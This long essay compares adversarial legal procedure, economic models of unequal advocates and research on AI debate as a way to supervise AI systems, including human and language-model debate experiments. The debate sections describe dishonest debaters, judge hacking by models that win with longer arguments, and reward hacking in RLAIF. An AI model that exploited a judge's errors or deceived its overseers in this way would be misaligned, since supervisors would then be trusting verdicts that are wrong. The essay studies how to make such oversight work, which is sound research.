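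Judges behaved much the same way in all three places. They opened the session with a speech to the whole room, which people who arrived late missed. After that they rarely explained anything, used phrases such as "prima facie case" and "meritorious defenses", and usually refused to answer questions. In "Townville", a man in custody who learned he had another hearing later that week asked how he could get to it, and the judge answered, "That's not my concern."

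A Centerville judge asked another jailed man whether he opposed a delay. When he said he wasn't sure what she meant, she asked whether he was seriously telling her he didn't know the word "oppose". In an interview, the same judge had told the researchers that people without lawyers are often too embarrassed to ask what a word means, and that judges have to be very patient with them.

The judges did ask questions about the facts, but this mostly helped the side that was better prepared. The person asking for the order had usually filled in a detailed form with the help of a domestic violence agency, and the judges took their questions from it. Defendants had no form and no comparable help. A typical judge asked them something like "Anything you want to tell me?", almost the same question the South Carolina judge asked Turner. Several judges cut people off when they tried to tell their story.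 One Plainville judge said that hearings take forever with two lawyers, but that he could get to the truth on his own.

The study is good evidence that training and encouragement can fail to change what judges do. It is weaker evidence of how often judges fail to help, because the researchers looked for patterns across hearings instead of scoring each one, and it doesn't show how many rulings were wrong. Eleven judges handling one kind of case can't represent the country, although the researchers chose these cases partly because courts had done more to improve how they handle them than they had for eviction or debt cases.

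Judges in a Washington, D.C. administrative court described themselves as much more helpful. Carpenter (2018), in *Active Judging and Access to Justice*, interviewed judges there who hear unemployment benefit appeals, the same kind of case as in the Massachusetts experiment. All of them were willing to relax procedures for people without lawyers, but they differed on whether to explain the law and how actively to draw out facts, even though they worked in the same court under the same guidance. These are the judges' own accounts, and the Centerville interview is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

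The burden of proof influenced how much the Washington judges would help a party. To see why it might, suppose an employer has to prove that a worker was fired for misconduct and leaves out half of its evidence. A judge who asks for the other half may get a more accurate picture, but is also building the case against the worker.

Other researchers have found judges who help more. *Access to justice and judging* (Toy-Cronin, 2025) reports on observed hearings in New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal, where adjudicators gave significant help, though within limits. *It Is Here We Are Loved* (Statz) describes judges in rural state and tribal courts who take an active role where there are few or no lawyers. Judges can clearly give this help, but whether a particular person gets it depends a great deal on the court and the judge.

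### Would a legal duty make judges help?

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the judges they watched were unsure what ethics rules allowed and under pressure to get through crowded schedules. They conclude that this won't improve without formal requirements, regular feedback and fewer cases per judge. Steinberg had earlier described the confusion about judges' role in *Adversary Breakdown and Judicial Role Confusion in "Small Case" Civil Justice* (2016). She proposed requiring courts to gather the facts, raise possible legal claims and draft the orders, a duty modelled on Social Security hearings.

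A formal duty may not be enough, since Centerville already had a limited one. The German rule is easier to enforce because the judge must record each hint and an appeals court can admit what the party would have said if given a hint. American trial courts of this kind produce few written opinions, and *Lawyerless Law Development* (Shanahan, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that appeals from them are minimal. A person who doesn't know what a judge should have asked probably won't know that the omission is a ground for appeal either. Recording hearings and reviewing a random sample of them would probably do more than adding to the ethics rules, because it wouldn't depend on the weaker party complaining.

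Some judges fear that helping one side will make them look biased. The law professor Russell Engler and others have replied that a judge can be impartial without being passive, since a judge's silence also affects the result when only one side knows what to say. This argument is convincing for neutral questions that both sides hear and can answer, but less so when a judge suggests a defence to one party, which is why the German courts draw a line there. In the protective-order hearings, the judges' questions seem to have unintentionally favoured the stronger side, so judges should worry at least as much about such bias as about looking biased when they help the weaker side.

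The hardest problem is still that the judge may not know what is missing. These rules work best when the judge has a clue, such as an unfair clause in the contract, a medical file showing that a test was never done, or a party who has mentioned only part of something important. The café owner gives no such clue if she talks only about the shelf.

A standard form like the one in *Turner* could partly solve this. If everyone sued for a debt had to answer "Did the other side ever agree to accept less?", the owner would probably remember the email. The judge would not need to suspect anything, and the joiner could hardly complain of bias when everyone gets the same form. But a form can only cover defences common enough for someone to have anticipated, and it has to be short enough that a frightened person without a lawyer will read it to the end.

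## Economic models of a judge who hears unequal advocates

If no form or question reminds the café owner of the email, the judge has to decide what to infer from her silence. Since the 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of this problem, in which two parties choose what evidence to find and show, and a judge draws conclusions from it. In several models, competition between self-interested parties leads the judge to the truth, but the most reassuring results assume both sides are about equally able to find and prove facts.

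### When a judge can simply believe what the parties prove

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, where the parties can withhold information but can't forge evidence, competition is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough.

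A second advocate may be unnecessary if the judge is sophisticated enough to draw inferences from silence. Suppose every flat for sale has an energy certificate graded from A to G, which the seller may keep private. If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average flat, sellers with an A will show their certificates. B is then the best grade left among the silent sellers, so sellers with a B do the same, and so on down to G. Buyers end up learning every grade, though each hears from only one self-interested seller. But this works only if buyers know that every seller has a certificate and wants a high price. If some sellers have lost their certificates, buyers can no longer conclude that a silent seller's flat is a G.

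A naive judge, who believes whatever the parties prove and infers nothing from what they omit, needs to hear from parties with opposing interests. In the café dispute, the joiner wants the judge to order a larger payment and the owner wants a smaller one. If the judge is about to order too much, the owner gains by producing evidence that brings the sum down to the correct figure, and the joiner likewise gains by correcting a sum that is too low. The judge therefore reaches the correct figure without having to suspect either party of hiding evidence.

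This argument requires that, for every wrong decision, at least one party prefers the right one, knows about the evidence and can prove it. The café owner would prefer the right decision, but she has forgotten the email. In other disputes the parties' interests are not opposed enough. Two firms bidding to build a bridge may both want the government to overestimate the traffic, so neither will correct the estimate. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a decision-maker in such a setting needs both competition and scepticism about what the parties have left out.

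Parties who have all the evidence may also withhold some of it because presenting it costs money. Emons and Fluet (2016) added this cost to a model of this kind and found that the parties typically never reveal everything. The judge can sometimes get a better result by barring one party from reporting, or by making non-binding statements that steer both parties towards a better pattern of reporting. This is an unusual form of active judging because the judge asks no questions about the facts.

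### What a judge should infer from silence

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fact exists that would win a client's case. If it exists, the client's advocate finds and presents it with probability *q*. If it doesn't exist, the advocate is always silent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the fact exists after the advocate has said nothing about it is

0.5(1 − *q*) ÷ [0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.5] = (1 − *q*) ÷ (2 − *q*)

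When an advocate is silent, the chance that the client has a winning fact is 9% if the advocate is strong (*q* = 0.9) and 41% if the advocate is weak (*q* = 0.3). In a hundred cases, the weak advocate presents a winning fact for 15 clients and is silent for the other 85, and 35 of those have one too. The strong advocate is silent for 55, and only five of those have one. A judge who mistakes a weak advocate for a strong one will be much too confident that silence means there was nothing to find.

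The same calculation applies to AI debate. If half of a model's answers contain a serious flaw and the opposing debater catches 30% of the flaws, 41% of the answers that survive its criticism are still flawed.

Whether the mistake changes a verdict depends on how sure the judge has to be. If the missing fact is an alibi, a criminal court that convicts when it is at least 90% sure of guilt will convict if it sees a 9% chance of an alibi and acquit if it sees a 41% chance. In a civil case, where the more likely version of events usually wins, the client loses either way because both figures are below 50%. The judge's view of the advocate matters more in a civil case when the fact was likely from the start. If there was a 70% chance that it existed, silence from the strong advocate lowers that to 19% and the client loses, while silence from the weak one lowers it only to 62% and the client wins.

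A judge who makes the right inference still doesn't have the evidence. In a hundred cases with that 70% starting chance, the weak advocate is silent for 79 clients, 49 of whom have the fact. A judge who mistakes the advocate for a strong one rules against all 79 and gets 49 wrong, while a judge who knows the advocate is weak rules for all 79 and gets 30 wrong. If the judge asked a question that prompted 40 of the 49 to produce the fact, then ruled for those 40 and against the other 39, nine rulings would be wrong.

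To make the right inference, the judge needs to know how likely the fact was at the outset and how often this advocate would have found it. An advocate's performance in court is a poor guide to how often they find such facts. Philadelphia's appointed lawyers, for example, may have matched the public defenders in the courtroom despite preparing much less. AI developers can estimate a debater's skill from its results in many earlier debates, but an overall rating may not show how often the debater misses a particular kind of flaw.

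People also seem to make this sort of inference badly even when they have what they need to make it. Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, ran an experiment in which anyone who understood how selection had distorted the information could easily correct for it. Essentially no participants corrected for it optimally, although their choices were far from random. The participants were not judges and their task was not a trial, so a trained judge might do better.

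### How allowing for weakness can reward it

In the example with the 70% starting chance, a judge who knows how good each advocate is will always rule for the weak advocate's client. The weak advocate presents the fact in 21 of 100 cases, and in the other 79 the judge does not hold his silence against the client. The strong advocate wins only the 63 cases in which she presents the fact. A client who understood this would hire the weak advocate and make sure the judge knew he was weak.

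A strong advocate who has found nothing could also pretend to be disorganized. If the judge believes her, she wins a case that she would otherwise lose. But if each kind of advocate has a hundred clients and every strong advocate with nothing to present does this, the judge sees 116 silent advocates who all look weak. Only 56 of their clients, or 48%, have the fact, so the judge rules against all 116 clients. The strong advocates therefore gain nothing by pretending, and the clients who lose include the 49 clients of truly weak advocates whom the allowance was meant to protect.

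A judge can reduce this problem by making allowances only for a weakness that nobody chose, such as an unskilled lawyer assigned by lot. Asking questions is also harder to exploit, because an advocate who pretends to be confused may get some help from the judge but can't produce an email that the client doesn't have.

### Putting the burden of proof on the better-informed side

With a burden of proof, a judge can decide how to treat silence without a calculation in each case. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two opposing parties. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even assuming that the lone arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well, because the arbitrator can then learn something when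 neither side proves its case.

In a simplified version, a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the claimant can prove it 90% of the time, and if it is false, the defendant can disprove it 30% of the time. When neither side proves anything, the claim is probably false, because the claimant would usually have proved a true one. The chance that it is true is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. The arbitrator should therefore put the burden of proof on the claimant, who is better informed.

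| How the arbitrator decides | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|
| Burden on the better-informed claimant | 5% |
| Burden on the less-informed defendant | 35% |
| Investigates alone, finds the truth 60% of the time and otherwise guesses | 20% |

With two advocates who each succeeded 60% of the time, the arbitrator would also be wrong in 20% of cases. So in this example, unequal advocates produce far fewer errors than equal ones with the same average ability, as long as the arbitrator knows which side is stronger and gives that side the burden of proof. An arbitrator who instead gives the weaker side the burden makes many more errors than one who investigates alone, and all of those errors hurt the weaker side.

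Courts rarely compare the two sides in this way. They mostly assign the burden by the type of issue, so a debtor has to prove that the creditor forgave the debt. This rule may suit most debtors, since they have good reason to keep proof of such a promise and the creditor would struggle to prove that he never made one. But it works badly for the forgetful café owner. When an employer has to prove that it fired a worker for misconduct, the burden falls on the side with the personnel files, which is consistent with Shin's argument. Rules for whole categories of people will misplace the burden in some cases, but they prevent anyone from shifting it by acting helpless.

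The burden of proof also affects how much evidence the parties look for, because they prepare for what they expect the court to infer. Demougin and Fluet (2006) found that courts and parties can settle into an inefficient pattern, and that guidelines telling courts where to place the burden can prevent this by coordinating their expectations. In their model, such guidelines become unnecessary if the court may take a more active role. In practice, German courts have both rules on the burden of proof and judges who must prompt the parties.

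### Why paid partisans may search harder

So far, each advocate's chance of finding evidence has been fixed. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked how to pay people to look for it. Their decision-maker wants evidence both for and against a change. Searching takes effort that nobody else can observe, and pay can depend only on the final decision. Evidence on only one side moves the decision that way. Evidence on both sides cancels out, so the decision is the same as if nobody had looked.

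Hiring one neutral investigator to search for evidence on both sides is expensive when the investigator's pay depends on the decision. Suppose each search costs the investigator $1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time, and the investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision favors either side. Searching one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching both earns it only 48% of the time, because evidence for one side sometimes cancels evidence for the other. The bonus must be at least $12,500 for the extra 8 percentage points to cover the cost of the second search. The investigator then expects to earn at least $6,000 for searches that cost $2,000. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus of this kind will persuade the investigator to search both sides.

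Hiring two advocates is cheaper. Each earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way, which happens 24% of the time when both search. A bonus of $4,167 therefore covers each advocate's $1,000 search cost on average, and the decision-maker expects to pay $2,000 in all. This assumes that pay can depend only on the decision, which is restrictive. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that also reward the information itself, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

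The argument depends on the two advocates being similar. If one advocate succeeds 70% of the time instead of 40%, the other wins only 12% of the time. The $4,167 bonus is then worth $500 on average to the weaker advocate, who stops searching because that doesn't cover the cost of the search. The decision-maker would have to double the bonus to keep the weaker advocate searching, which few courts have any way to do.

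Money for the investigation can also run out. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower cost to society than inquisitorial procedure. But they concluded that inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas in an adversarial system that spending depends mostly on the parties' wealth.

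Pay for winning also can't fully explain why some lawyers search harder. Philadelphia's public defenders prepared thoroughly on a fixed salary, perhaps because working in pairs and with investigators led them to search harder, as a bonus does in the model.

### Juries that take selected evidence at face value

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modeled a jury that makes two mistakes. It treats the evidence as a random sample, although each party shows only evidence that helps its own case, and it starts with a bias towards one side. Froeb and Kobayashi found that the jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

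For example, suppose a dispute turns on the quality of the joiner's work, and 60% of his past customers are satisfied. He interviews customers and calls the satisfied ones as witnesses, and the café owner does the same with the dissatisfied ones. The jury takes the share of satisfied witnesses as the share of satisfied customers. Ten interviews yield six useful witnesses on average for the joiner but only four for the owner, so the joiner's witnesses are cheaper and he calls more of them. If both sides have the same amount at stake, pay the same for an interview and stop when another witness isn't worth the cost, then in a standard model of such contests they call witnesses in a ratio of exactly 6 to 4.

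Bias has the same effect as testimony the jury has already heard. If the jurors dislike joiners as much as if three unhappy customers had already testified, the owner saves money by calling three fewer witnesses, and the balance ends up the same. This result requires both parties to produce some evidence, because it breaks down if the bias is so strong that the owner doesn't need to call anyone.

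It also fails if searching costs one side more. If each interview costs the owner three times as much as the joiner, perhaps because she has to close the café to do it, the ratio becomes 18 to 4, and the jury concludes that 82% of customers are satisfied. If only 40% were satisfied, the ratio would be 12 to 6, and the jury would conclude that two-thirds were. In this model, competition corrects the jury's own bias but not the bias caused by unequal search costs.

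*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) presents a later model that compares the two procedures as ways of estimating a number. The adversarial court bases its estimate on each side's most favourable piece of evidence, while an idealized inquisitor averages a neutral sample. Neither method is always better, because the parties are better informed but the inquisitor is impartial.

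Unequal effort distorts the adversarial estimate. Suppose quotes for a repair are spread evenly between nothing and $1,000, so the average is $500. If each side collects nine quotes and shows the judge only its most favorable one, one side will show about $900 and the other about $100, and a judge who splits the difference gets $500. If the side that wants a low figure can afford only one quote, that quote will be $500 on average, and the judge's estimate will average $700.

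### Laboratory comparisons of the two procedures

The experiment in which law students bought facts about a stabbing tested whether partisans search harder. Each additional fact cost more than the last, and only the partisan students were paid partly according to the verdict. Lind and colleagues found that when only a quarter of the facts favoured the client, partisans bought about 26 facts on average and neutral students about 20. When half or three-quarters of the facts were favourable, the two groups' purchases did not differ significantly.

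This only partly supports the idea that partisans search harder, and the neutral students' effort suggests that people may investigate conscientiously without a bonus. The court also learned no more from partisans, since a pair of attorneys presented about 18 to 20 different facts under every arrangement. Each of these averages comes from only five to ten pairs. The researchers formed the pairs afterwards from students who had worked alone in cubicles, sometimes against an imaginary opponent.

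The extra effort by students with bad facts doesn't contradict the prediction that a weaker advocate gives up. Those students had weak evidence, not weak skills, and everyone paid the same prices for facts, so the experiment doesn't show how an advocate responds to an opponent who is better at searching.

Partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own side than those who faced a neutral attorney. Lind and colleagues suggest that the more competitive students misread harmful facts as helpful. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them tended to pass on more harmful facts, which supports this explanation. This resembles the "defense lawyer syndrome" that an appointed lawyer in Philadelphia described.

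*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) studied who should ask the questions in a dispute. Two players disputed a sum of money, and a referee decided between them. In the adversarial version, the players controlled the questioning and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning and the players were only witnesses. The player who deserved to lose knew a discrediting fact, and the experimenters varied whether the opponent knew anything about it.

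The inquisitorial version revealed more hidden facts and led to more accurate decisions when the opponent knew nothing, but the adversarial version did better on both measures when the opponent had a clue about what the fact was. This suggests that an opponent is useful mainly when they have some idea of what to ask. If the joiner had forgiven the debt in a note to his accountant, and the owner had never heard of the note, she would have no better idea than the judge of where to look.

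Letting the parties question each other can also backfire. Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, modelled a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the judge that the opponent is withholding something. Both parties then become less likely to gather information, and decisions get worse. The later version, *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, attributes the harm to cross-examination without appropriate safeguards, such as letting the witness's own side ask follow-up questions or having the court lead the questioning. A weak advocate may need these safeguards most, since a lawyer who has found nothing can look much like one who is hiding something.

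Sometimes the players and the referee failed to bring out the decisive fact. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) uses these cases to test Shin's theory, which requires the judge to draw the right conclusion when neither side proves anything. The referees did not reason as the theory assumes, and the inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in these cases. Adversarial referees were also more likely than inquisitorial ones to divide the money equally.

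An equal division can favour the stronger side, even though it sounds fair. In the simplified version of Shin's model, the claim has a 12.5% chance of being true when neither side has proved anything, so a referee who splits the money gives the better-informed claimant half of a sum that is probably not owed. A fixed rule that the claimant loses unless the claim is proved would avoid this, and the referee would not have to interpret the lack of proof.

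## Debates between skilled humans at New York University

Economists who model a trial have to assume how often an advocate misses a winning fact, but researchers who run a debate experiment can count the misses because they have the answer key and the text the debaters argued about. Michael and colleagues seem to have been the first to do this, at New York University in 2023. They wanted to know how debate would work with very capable AI systems. The models of the time argued poorly, so the researchers hired competitive student debaters as stand-ins. They then examined every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict to find out why.

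### Hidden stories and verified quotes

The debates were about questions on science fiction stories averaging 28,000 characters. Most people given 45 seconds with the story had answered these questions wrongly, but everyone given unlimited time had answered them correctly. The two debaters had read the story, and the judge had not. The judge chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often picked as the best decoy.

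Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from the university's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotes and showed their place in the story, so the judge could trust the wording of a quote but not a debater's claims about its context. The two debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns replying. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question either debater, and decided whether to go on.

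Michael and colleagues decided to let judges ask questions after piloting debates without them. In those pilots, judges sometimes remained confused about basic points. The debates also often ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how strong their argument looked to someone who had not read the story.

Judges earned a score for each debate:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stays at 50% throughout a short debate scores about −1. A judge who is 99% sure of an answer scores close to 0 if it is right and below −6 if it is wrong. An extra round lowers the score only slightly, so a judge who is 90% sure should continue if another round would raise this to 92%.

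Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested a shorter kind of debate in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave judges one argument and one counter-argument for each answer, plus a few minutes with the story. Judges did about as well without the arguments. Michael and colleagues suspected those judges had learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters. They also thought debaters have less reason to be truthful when they know nobody will answer their last turn.

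### How much the opponent helped

Judges' accuracy was 84% across 154 debates and 74% across 96 consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story. Some of the questions had faulty answers, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would have scored only about 92.5%.

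Michael (2024), the lead author, later cautioned in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the result covers only one kind of question. There is now some evidence from another kind. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about science and technology before human judges. About half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy.

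### What went wrong in the failed debates

Michael and colleagues tagged each wrong verdict with everything that seemed to have contributed to it. These were the most common problems, along with one rarer one:

| Problem | Wrong verdicts in debates | Wrong verdicts in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
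| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Honest side said something false and was caught | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

These percentages come from only about 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The 46% represents eleven debates and the 21% represents five. With so few cases, the margin of error runs from about 28% to 65% for the first figure and from about 9% to 40% for the second. We therefore can't tell from the table whether debaters or judges were more often at fault.

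The tagging also can't establish what caused the wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues did not publish the same tags for the roughly 130 debates that ended correctly. If honest debaters left out important evidence just as often in those debates, the omissions may have mattered little. The taggers had also taken part in the experiment and knew which verdicts were wrong, which makes it easy to see an omission as decisive.

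If better use of the evidence had rescued all eleven debates, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 92%, close to the most that the faulty questions allowed. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because the average failed debate had more than two tags, and an honest debater who quotes the right line still loses if the judge overlooks it.

The table gives little information about mistakes by dishonest debaters, which Michael and colleagues found hard to identify. To spot one, a researcher has to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Some correct verdicts may therefore have come from poor lying rather than good arguments for the truth.

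### A judge who stopped too early

Two debaters argued over whether cold logic had completely won over Robert, the narrator of a story called "The Avenger", who has killed a man named Peter. The honest debater argued that Robert still had feelings and quoted a line about a tear running down his cheek. The opponent quoted Robert saying that he does not comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. The judge assumed that another round would add little and ended the debate, assigning a 70% probability to the wrong answer.

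The honest debater had a good reply. According to the opponent's own summary, Robert made that speech in a flashback, before the killing. The tear could therefore show that he had changed. The honest debater's opening was thin, but the judge ended the debate before the debater could improve it.

In another debate, later rounds reversed the judge's opinion. The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in "The Cool War", sells weapons to two Cubans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer, that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The honest debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice in a stolen car. He had taken the invoice from the Cubans and was setting them up to take the blame for his own plans. Two rounds after the opening statements, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

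### Why a poor opponent can be like no opponent

A different judge heard the same question in a consultancy and got it wrong. The consultant argued for the wrong answer and kept returning to Pashkov's remark that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge suspected something was missing, and over eleven rounds he asked for evidence for the other answer, a summary of the plot, and the beginning and end of the story. The consultant supplied all of these, but the summary left out the stolen car. The judge finally put 60% on the wrong answer, noting that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

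This judge needed one line from the middle of the story, and nobody had the job of quoting it. If the honest debater in the other session had overlooked that line, the judge there would have lacked it too. The most common problems in consultancies (52%) and debates (46%) are so similar for this reason. In both, the decisive evidence is in the story but nobody quotes it, and the judge doesn't know what to ask for.

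A poor opponent may be worse than none in one respect. A judge in a consultancy knows that nobody will challenge the expert and can discount the expert's claims. In a debate, a claim that the opponent leaves unchallenged seems to have survived a test. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why debaters needed fewer quotes per round than consultants. The judge gains false confidence if the opponent missed a flaw in the claim, as with a silent advocate in court.

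The experiment gives mixed support for this worry. At confidence levels below 90%, judges of human debates were right more often than they expected, while judges of consultancies were right less often than they expected. But debate judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

Judges could occasionally make up for a missing opponent. In a consultancy about the story "Muck Man", the consultant claimed that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling" was superhuman powers. The judge noticed from the position numbers that there was a gap between two quotes and asked for all of the missing text. The consultant supplied part of it, and the judge asked again. According to the missing text, hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, which pointed to the correct answer, that convicts did it for shorter sentences. This took nine rounds and an unusually persistent judge, and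 it depended on the quotes having position numbers.

### Three remedies on the judge's side

Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements, and again whenever they change their preferred answer. In about eight debates, a third of those that failed, the judge ended the debate too early at one of these points. The rule adds little work and is easy to enforce, and it would have given the honest debater in "The Avenger" a chance to reply. It would not help a debater who has no better argument to offer in the next round.

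They also want judges to report calibrated probabilities instead of just picking a winner. If a confusing debate leaves the judge at 60%, whoever relies on the verdict can treat the question as unsettled and investigate further. This would have helped with the consultancy on "The Cool War", but not with verdicts that are confident and wrong. Anyone who acted only on verdicts with at least 95% confidence would still have been wrong about one time in eight. Training with regular feedback might reduce these errors, although these judges already learned the correct answer after every session.

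The third remedy is leniency. Under the original debate proposal, a judge should automatically vote against a debater who is caught lying. That makes sense if both debaters play perfectly, because an honest debater would never need to say anything false. Real debaters misread things, so Michael and colleagues told their judges only to decide which answer was correct. The judges mostly punished exposed falsehoods severely anyway.

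An honest debater lost a debate about the title of the story "Jupiter's Joke" because of a mistake that had little to do with the title. The debater said that some emeralds were already on Jupiter, the opponent showed that they had been hidden on Mars, and the debater admitted having read too quickly. The judge called the mistake that side's second "flat-out lie" and put 90% on the wrong answer, even though the opponent had conceded having no direct evidence for a central part of that answer.

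In another debate, the honest debater lied about the plot, apparently thinking it would help, and lost when the opponent exposed the lie. Leniency is harder to defend in that case. Judges usually can't tell a slip from a lie, so leniency toward honest debaters will also benefit dishonest ones. Judges would do better to ask how much the false statement matters to the answer and what remains of the argument without it. Michael and colleagues expect harsh penalties to become more useful as debaters improve and make fewer innocent mistakes.

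### Would identical models remove the difference in skill?

Michael and colleagues also respond to critics of adversarial trials. They cite Frankel on lawyers' tricks, and the law professor Keith Findley on American prosecutors, who have more money than the defence and better access to police, laboratories and crime scenes. They reply that in AI debate, differences in skill or access "may be solved by using an identical model to debate either side". This would be an advantage over a trial, because no court can give both parties the same lawyer. Researchers have since tested the idea in debates between language models, and some of the 2023 results are already relevant to it.

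A developer can give two copies of a model the same documents, but equal access did not prevent omissions in the human debates. Both debaters had read the whole story, and honest debaters still left out important evidence in eleven of the failed debates.

Equal skill is harder to guarantee, because a model may argue one side better than the other. Michael and colleagues also ran sessions with GPT-4, then a leading model. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% if it argued for the right one. Its lies were easy to spot, perhaps because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer.

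An imbalance like this helps the judge, but it may depend on what the model believes rather than on what is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe, but it tested only subjective questions, which have no answer key. If the effect also holds for factual questions, the copy assigned to the truth will be the weaker advocate whenever the model is mistaken, which is when a supervisor most needs the debate to work.

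One role can also be harder than the other. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to propose answers and to criticize them. The critic won almost every time until they limited the length of its criticisms.

Matching the debaters perfectly would not fix the main problem in the error table, which is that honest debaters missed things. If two copies of a model both overlook the invoice in the stolen car, the judge won't hear about it. A later project at the same university had this problem with questions about computer code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots of ten debates each, in which the same model argued both sides from the same instructions. On easy questions, the models argued for the wrong answer too poorly to make a useful test. On harder ones, the debaters on both sides made too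 many mistakes, and the researchers dropped the project in that form.

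## Language models of unequal strength arguing against each other

With a language model, unlike a student debater, researchers can increase persuasiveness slightly while leaving everything else about the debate unchanged. For example, they can have the model write many drafts of an argument and keep the best one. In late 2023, Khan and colleagues produced twenty debaters of differing strength and had them debate each other in a tournament. The models are now obsolete, but the tournament was a useful way to separate a debater's skill from the advantage of being right.

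### A tournament of twenty debaters

Like the debates at New York University, these used hidden science fiction stories and verified quotes. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 150 words, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the winner.

The debaters used GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. To strengthen a debater, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. Another model, which had not seen the story, then chose the most persuasive version. Some debaters instead revised their arguments after criticism, which helped less.

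A full tournament would have taken 190 matches, so each debater played only four, mostly against opponents with similar records. A match covered 291 questions. The debaters argued each question twice, once from each side, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

The results gave each debater an Elo rating, the kind that chess players use to predict how often one player will beat another. Each debater also received two separate ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect ones. These predict how often the judge will be right:

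chance of a correct verdict = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

Here E_C is the honest debater's rating for correct answers, and E_I is the opponent's rating for incorrect ones. If the two are equal, the judge is right half the time. If E_C is 400 points higher, the odds are ten to one, and the judge is right 91% of the time.

The appendix gives overall ratings for three of the debaters, on a scale where the basic version of Claude 2.1 has 0 points. GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts has 141, Claude 2.1 with the best of four has 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best of 16 has −60. With its 201-point lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates, averaged over both sides.

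Stronger debaters gained more from defending the correct answer, so when Khan and colleagues had copies of the same model debate each other, the judge was right more often if the model was a strong debater. When copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time and human judges were right 88% of the time. According to the formula, defending the correct answer gave an advantage of about 200 points with the GPT-4-Turbo judge and 350 with the human judges.

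Part of this advantage may have arisen because models trained to be honest sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer, even when instructed not to. Khan and colleagues therefore chose instructions that made debaters win more often rather than ones that made the judge more accurate. If a debater always conceded when assigned the wrong answer, the judge would be perfectly accurate, but a supervisor could not rely on a deceptive model to concede.

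The ratings also reflect more than the quality of the arguments. Model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so debaters with a higher word limit earned higher ratings. This is a simple case of judge hacking, or winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. A strict word limit reduced the problem. Human judges also had different preferences from model judges. They were about equally accurate with the debaters rated 79 and −60, and less accurate with either than with GPT-4-Turbo.

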